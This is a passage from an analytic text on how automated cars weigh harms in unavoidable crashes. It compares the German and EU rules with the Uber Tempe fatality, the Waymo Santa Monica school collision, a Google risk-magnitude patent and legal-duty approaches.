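| Possible basis for a decision | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German Act and decree | EU regulation, 2022 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age or sex | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
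| Occupants before people outside | Forbidden if it sacrifices uninvolved people | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Number of people | Members disagreed | Open | Open |
| Keeping danger away from uninvolved people | Required | Open | Open |
| Who caused the danger | Open | Open | Open |

The bans on personal characteristics exclude the Moral Machine visitors' preferences for saving women, the young and the fit, as well as ethical valences based on age group or gender. A utilitarian could not program a German car to save the most years of life, because the car would have to consider age. The bans do not exclude saving more people, the most stable preference in the surveys, or giving less weight to someone who caused the danger, for example by crossing illegally, because that is an action rather than a personal characteristic.

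Frailty is harder to classify. Under the EU regulation, cars should consider vulnerability, and a pedestrian is more vulnerable than a driver. But an 85-year-old is also more vulnerable than a 25-year-old, and accounting for that would mean weighing age or physical constitution. The likely solution is to consider the type of road user but not the individual. As with the Munich planner, the car would then underestimate the danger to frail people. The bans on weighing such traits apply only when harm is unavoidable, however, so a car may still slow down when it detects children or elderly people near the road.

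The German and EU rules protect people outside the car, but neither stops a manufacturer from giving occupants less weight than everyone else, which few manufacturers are likely to want.

Neither the German Act nor the EU regulation prohibits any of the three trajectories in the example in itself. A car may not be programmed to brake in its lane (A) on the grounds that its occupant matters more than the pedestrian, but it may be programmed to do so on the grounds that the pedestrian caused the danger or that the car should stay in its lane. It may also be programmed to take B to minimise total risk, or C to spare the cyclist. These rules mostly restrict the reasons for a decision, so an inspector could not tell from the car's movements alone whether it had complied.

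Kirchmair criticises this freedom. He argues that people can follow general instructions, such as to reduce harm, but software needs numbers. The missing numbers are the weights and exchange rates discussed in earlier sections. He also argues that the state should not leave decisions about life and death to private companies.

### Delayed braking in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen when a company sets such numbers by itself. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The employee who was supposed to watch the road was looking at a phone.

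The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car detected Herzberg about six seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it did not determine that she was walking into the car's path (summarised in Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*).

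According to the NTSB's 2019 report, Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the software often detected dangers that did not exist, and braking hard for each one would have made the car jerky and unpredictable. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or look for another path, and the human could take over.

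Uber had also limited braking to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³. The EU regulation now sets the same jerk limit for standing passengers but lifts it in emergencies. At that jerk limit, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². When the delay ended, only 0.2 seconds remained before the crash, in which the car could have slowed by 0.1 m/s.

The software did not brake as hard as those limits allowed. Uber had designed it to use maximum braking only if this would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, the car sounded a warning and began to slow gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

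When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at about 43 mph (19.2 m/s), about 22 m from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, if it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have reached her at √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph. With the jerk limit but no delay, the speed would have been about 35 mph. The one-second delay mattered even more than the jerk limit, because it left only about 3 m for braking. These figures ignore the brakes' own response time.

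A car that brakes suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind, so avoiding needless hard stops is a matter of safety as well as comfort. But this cannot justify braking gently once a collision with a pedestrian is certain. Utilitarianism, maximin and a duty to protect pedestrians would all favour braking as hard as possible, and even a selfish occupant would gain nothing from a faster impact. The software counted only whether a crash was prevented, so it gave no weight to making one less severe.

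The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber had relied on the employee to handle emergencies and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit and let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions.

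### A child near a school in Santa Monica

Waymo's account of a collision in January 2026 describes a much better response to an emergency, but the car's approach speed is still in question. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is based partly on video from the car and a school camera. On the morning of 23 January, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and was empty. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

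Axios, in *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo also said that, in its computer model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

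Even if that estimate is right, it mainly concerns how quickly the car reacted. A careful human driver might have approached more slowly. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. By Waymo's figures, braking reduced the square of the car's speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of the speed is 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car just before it reached her. This calculation assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance from the car, and a small error in the reported speeds could reverse the result.

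The US road safety agency, NHTSA, took up a similar question on 28 January, when it opened a preliminary evaluation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The evaluation covers how an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's software behave around schools, whether they keep to speed limits and what they do after an impact. The NTSB is conducting a separate investigation, which was still open in September 2026, and intends to issue safety recommendations.

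NHTSA's document says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes vehicles waiting in a queue. In either case, a driver could expect children to step out from between vehicles outside a school in the morning. The EU regulation, which does not apply in California, explicitly requires cars to anticipate hidden pedestrians and cyclists.

In the Santa Monica collision, the car had no occupants and could brake without steering towards anyone else, so the collision was not a moral dilemma. The important trade-off came earlier, between driving more slowly past the queue and making faster progress.

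### Patents and legal duties

Developers have published little about how their cars would weigh one person's safety against another's. A Google patent from 2014, a rare example with numbers, describes a car that is stuck behind a truck and could move to get a better view of a traffic light. Before moving, the car multiplies the probability of each possible bad event by a "risk magnitude" and compares the total with the value of the information it would gain. The patent's example assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road and 20,000 to being hit by an oncoming vehicle.

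The calculation has the same form as Goodall's formula for comparing trajectories. With the patent's illustrative values, the car would accept up to five times as high a chance of being hit by an oncoming vehicle to avoid hitting a pedestrian, so it would not put occupants first. A patent does not show that a company used the method or would choose the same values for cars on the road.

Chris Gerdes and colleagues at Stanford University have proposed starting from the duties the law already gives drivers. A car owes reasonable care to everyone on the road and normally follows the traffic rules. In exceptional situations it may break a rule, for instance by crossing a solid line, if that prevents a collision without endangering anyone else. If another person's mistake causes the danger, the car should try to avoid hitting that person without violating its duty to a third person.

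In the three-trajectory example, this approach excludes B because the cyclist has done nothing wrong. The choice between A and C is less clear, since the duty of care covers the occupant as well as the pedestrian. Courts and drivers already know these duties, so engineers do not have to invent a moral theory. However, "reasonable care" is vague, and courts usually decide what it means after a crash, while a planner has to be given a number beforehand. The duties also developed for humans, who can rarely compare several trajectories in a tenth of a second, so a stricter duty might be reasonable for a car that can.

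### What outsiders cannot see

The public cannot check which of these approaches, if any, a company uses. Holstein (2018) notes in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* that the source code of automated cars is typically a commercial secret, and that lawmakers have preferred to test how the cars behave. Such testing works reasonably well for common situations, but unavoidable crashes are too rare to test this way. Holstein cites an estimate that automated cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show statistically that they fail less often than human drivers. Even a small software change could require driving those miles again.

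An investigator could learn from the crash data the law requires that a car swerved, but might not be able to find out whether it did so to protect its occupant. German law requires a car's registered keeper to store its position, speed, acceleration and software status, among other data, when there is an accident or a near miss. The EU regulation requires cars to record when an emergency manoeuvre begins and ends, and the reason for it where appropriate. Neither list includes the trajectories the planner rejected, the risks it predicted for each person or the weights it used.

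Inspectors might not be able to answer the question from the code either, because a neural network may have no separate weight for each person's risk. They would then have to run the software through many simulated emergencies, changing one detail at a time, such as whether the car is empty, to see whether its choices change. Outsiders could do this without seeing the code, but only if the manufacturer let them test the software its cars use.
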